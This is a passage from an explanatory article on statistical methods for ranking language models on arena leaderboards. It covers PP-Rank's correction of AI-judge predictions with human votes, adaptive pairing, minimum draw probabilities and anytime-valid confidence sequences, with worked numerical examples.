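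Suppose the judge predicts that A will beat B on 70% of 30,000 unrated prompts. On the prompts with human votes, it predicted 69%, but A won only 60%. The judge overestimated A's win rate by 9 points, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 9 = 61%. This is one point higher than the votes alone would give, because the prompts with votes happened to suit A slightly less than the unrated ones.

The estimate is more precise than one from votes alone if the gap between vote and prediction varies less than the votes do, which is true only of a good judge. PP-Rank therefore multiplies the predictions by a weight λ, estimated from the data, that is close to 1 for a perfect judge and close to 0 for a useless one. In large samples, the ratings should be at least as precise overall as without the judge.

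The same correction works for Bradley-Terry ratings. PP-Rank then calculates an interval for the rating difference between every two models, wide enough that all the intervals contain the true differences at once with the stated probability. For ten models with equally precise and independent ratings, a 90% interval must extend about 2.9 standard errors to each side, instead of the 1.6 that would be enough for a single difference. PP-Rank derives each model's possible ranks from these intervals, whereas Arena uses intervals for the models' individual ratings. The choice of a reference model therefore cannot change PP-Rank's ranks.

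*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) had already used a small set of human votes to correct an AI judge and produce ranges of possible ranks, but its approach did not allow for pairing that responds to earlier votes. Sargent and colleagues applied the standard technique behind it to the pairing policies from the section on near-copies. Nominal 90% intervals contained the worst pair's true difference 86% of the time under the arena's 2024 formula, 17% under an imitation of the 2025 policy and 0% when most battles were among the top five. With PP-Rank, the figure stayed at 87% or 88% throughout. With the judge's predictions and no human votes, it was 0% under every policy, which is good evidence that an AI judge cannot simply replace voters.

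### How much the judge and the pairing helped

Sargent and colleagues simulated an arena of ten models, using real prompts and answers but a scoring model in place of voters. The AI judge was an average of ten judges. About 27.5% of the votes were ties, roughly the same share as on Arena.

One experiment measured how often 10,000 battles were enough to certify the best of ten models and rule out the other nine. The targeted rule drew 90% of battles from pairs that included at least one model that had not yet been certified as best or ruled out.

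| Pairing | AI judge | Runs that certified the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | No | 38% |
| Targeted | No | 52% |
| Targeted | Yes | 74% |

With 200 runs for each method, neither improvement is likely to be due to chance. The judge added 22 percentage points and the better pairing added 14, so an operator who wants a clearer leader may gain more from a good judge than from a better pairing schedule.

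In a broader test, where most battles were among the five leading models, the judge cut the mean squared error of the ratings by 36%, about as much as 56% more votes would have. The average confidence interval shrank by 19%, but the average range of possible ranks shrank only from 2.07 to 1.87. PP-Rank recovered the complete order in 36% of runs, compared with 29% for votes alone. Gains of this size would help the leader of the mathematics table, but would probably not narrow its range of possible ranks from 1 to 29 down to a clear first place.

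The gains could also be smaller with real visitors. The artificial voter is an AI model, and AI judges may predict its preferences more easily than those of thousands of people with different tastes.

A second set of experiments, all synthetic, used the judge to save money. The four models were priced at $40, $3, $0.16 and $0.07 per million tokens (the units of text that developers charge for). The pairing rule favored the two cheapest models and drew random pairs the rest of the time. A random pair costs about 94 times as much as the cheapest pair on average, so if 10% of battles were random, they would account for about 91% of the bill. PP-Rank used the fewest random draws that kept the ratings at least as precise as ratings from votes alone.

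| Correlation between the judge's predictions and true preferences | Cost saved |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

The largest reported saving, 53%, requires a perfect judge, and a judge with a respectable correlation of 0.71 saves only about a seventh of the cost. Both figures cover only the cost of the battles. The semisynthetic experiment also used judge scores for ten models' answers to each of 30,000 unrated prompts, and a real operator would have to pay to generate and judge those answers.

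### A minimum chance for every pair

Sargent and colleagues prove that if human votes are noisy and a pair's chance of being drawn shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can improve at the usual speed. This holds even if the pair's result seems obvious to the operator, and an imperfect AI judge doesn't remove the limit.

Suppose the chance that a given pair of models meets in the site's nth battle is 1 in n, so 1 in 1,000 at the thousandth battle. The pair will meet about 14 times in the first million battles but only about twice in the next nine million, so those later battles provide almost no new data on how the two models compare.

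The usual remedy is to draw a fixed share of battles evenly from all pairs. With 100 models there are 4,950 pairs, and if 10% of battles are random, each pair has a guaranteed chance of

$$\frac{0.1}{4{,}950} = \frac{1}{49{,}500}$$

On a site with 10,000 votes a day, each pair is guaranteed about one battle every five days. At that rate, 50 battles would take about eight months. With the 427 models in Arena's text table, the guarantee falls to one battle in about 910,000, so 9.2 million votes would guarantee each pair only about ten battles on average.

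Such a small minimum keeps the method valid but can leave the ratings noisy. If the other 90% of battles are spread evenly among the top ten of the 100 models, a vote on a rarely drawn pair counts 991 times as much as a vote on a pair of top-ten models. An AI judge helps because those large weights then multiply only the gap between the vote and the judge's prediction. A larger share of random battles would also help, but it would leave fewer battles for the question the operator wants to answer.

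Jayasinghe and colleagues need a similar condition to prove that their ratings converge, and they also meet it by drawing some pairs at random. CoArena guarantees only that every eligible agent has some chance of being selected in each draw, which doesn't by itself set a fixed minimum chance for every pair.

Retiring one of the 100 models breaks the guarantee immediately, because the chance of drawing each of its 99 pairs falls from 1 in 49,500 to zero. The 2024 formula for win rates divides a pair's weighted wins by the number of battles on the whole site. Suppose the retired model had won 60% of its battles against model B during the site's first million battles. After another million battles without the retired model, the same wins would give a win rate of 30%. In the weighted rating fit, the retired model's pairs would count half as much as pairs that remained active throughout.

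The operator can correct the arithmetic by counting only the battles held while both models were available. This restores the 60% win rate, but that rate comes from the old prompts and voters. A newly added model causes the same problem in reverse, because its pairs had zero chance of being drawn before it joined. PP-Rank assumes a fixed list of models and a fixed mix of prompts, and Sargent and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work.

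### Intervals that stay valid at every look

Visitors and developers check leaderboards repeatedly without waiting for a planned end date, and each check increases the chance of seeing a false lead. If two models are equally good and an operator tests the gap between them at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced times, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

Rankings of several models are even more prone to error when results are checked repeatedly. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked the results 200 times. Ordinary methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement about ranks in 30% to 51% of runs. Operators make this worse if they stop collecting data when the order looks clear, because false leads also look clear.

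Khosravi and Huo's solution uses imaginary bets on benchmarks in which all models answer the same questions. For each pair of models, a gambler starts with one unit of money and repeatedly stakes a fixed share of it on one model outscoring the other. If that model is no better, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. This limit applies to the whole sequence of bets, so checking more often doesn't raise the chance.

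Suppose the gambler always stakes a quarter of the money. Each question that only the favored model answers correctly multiplies the money by 1.25, and each that only its rival answers correctly multiplies it by 0.75. After 20 wins and 5 losses, the gambler has 20.6 units, enough to certify the favored model as better. An ordinary one-sided 5% test, planned in advance for 25 such questions, would need only 18 wins.

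Comparing more models requires stronger evidence. With 100 models there are 9,900 ordered pairs, so a simple correction multiplies the threshold of 20 units by 9,900, to 198,000. Money grows exponentially when one model really is better, so reaching the higher threshold takes only about four times as many questions. Khosravi and Huo do somewhat better by testing complete orderings of the models. They discard an ordering when the bets against it have done well enough on average, and report only what holds in every remaining ordering. Eight models already have 545,835 possible orderings, counting ties, so larger tables need a shortcut.

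The method lets an evaluator retire a model at any time based on the scores so far. The evaluator freezes its bets and keeps using them. This works because the target is the model's average score on a stable set of questions. In an arena, later visitors may ask different questions, so old votes may no longer be representative.

Khosravi and Huo exclude battles and adaptively chosen questions. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for battles called SERPANT. It also accumulates evidence for each pair in a way that allows constant checking, and it remains valid when the operator chooses pairs adaptively. According to Khosravi and Huo, SERPANT divides the permitted error equally among all ordered pairs and then uses transitivity: if A is certainly better than B, and B than C, then A is better than C.

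For a single rating, a standard confidence interval that stays valid however often it is checked (the normal mixture) is at least 55% wider than an ordinary 95% interval. A model with 3,000 votes would have a margin of about ±19 points instead of ±12, and getting back to ±12 would take about 2.4 times as many votes. The mathematics leader's rank range of 1 to 29 would probably widen if Arena made its ranks valid for daily checking.

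Khosravi and Huo report a smaller loss. When they checked the results only once, at the halfway point or later, their method certified about as many comparisons as the strongest ordinary method. Part of the reason may be that a benchmark has a fixed number of questions, so the uncertainty disappears as the remaining questions run out. An arena has no fixed number of questions, so its operator shouldn't count on a loss this small.

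### What has run on a live arena

Of these schemes, only CoArena's has its own arena. Kovuru and Jannu describe it as a site where real users submit tasks, but they publish no measurements from it. Shan and colleagues replayed old votes, Jayasinghe and colleagues used simulated comparisons, and PP-Rank used artificial voters. No published result yet shows how many votes from real visitors any of the four schemes would save.

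A live arena would also have to adapt the rules to its visitors, because VB-EGE selects a particular criterion for a battle, such as code, and the arena has to wait until someone types a programming question. The software could classify each prompt before choosing the models, and send mathematics questions to the models whose order is least certain. It would then have to record the draw probability for that prompt as well as for the pair, or the weights would be wrong.
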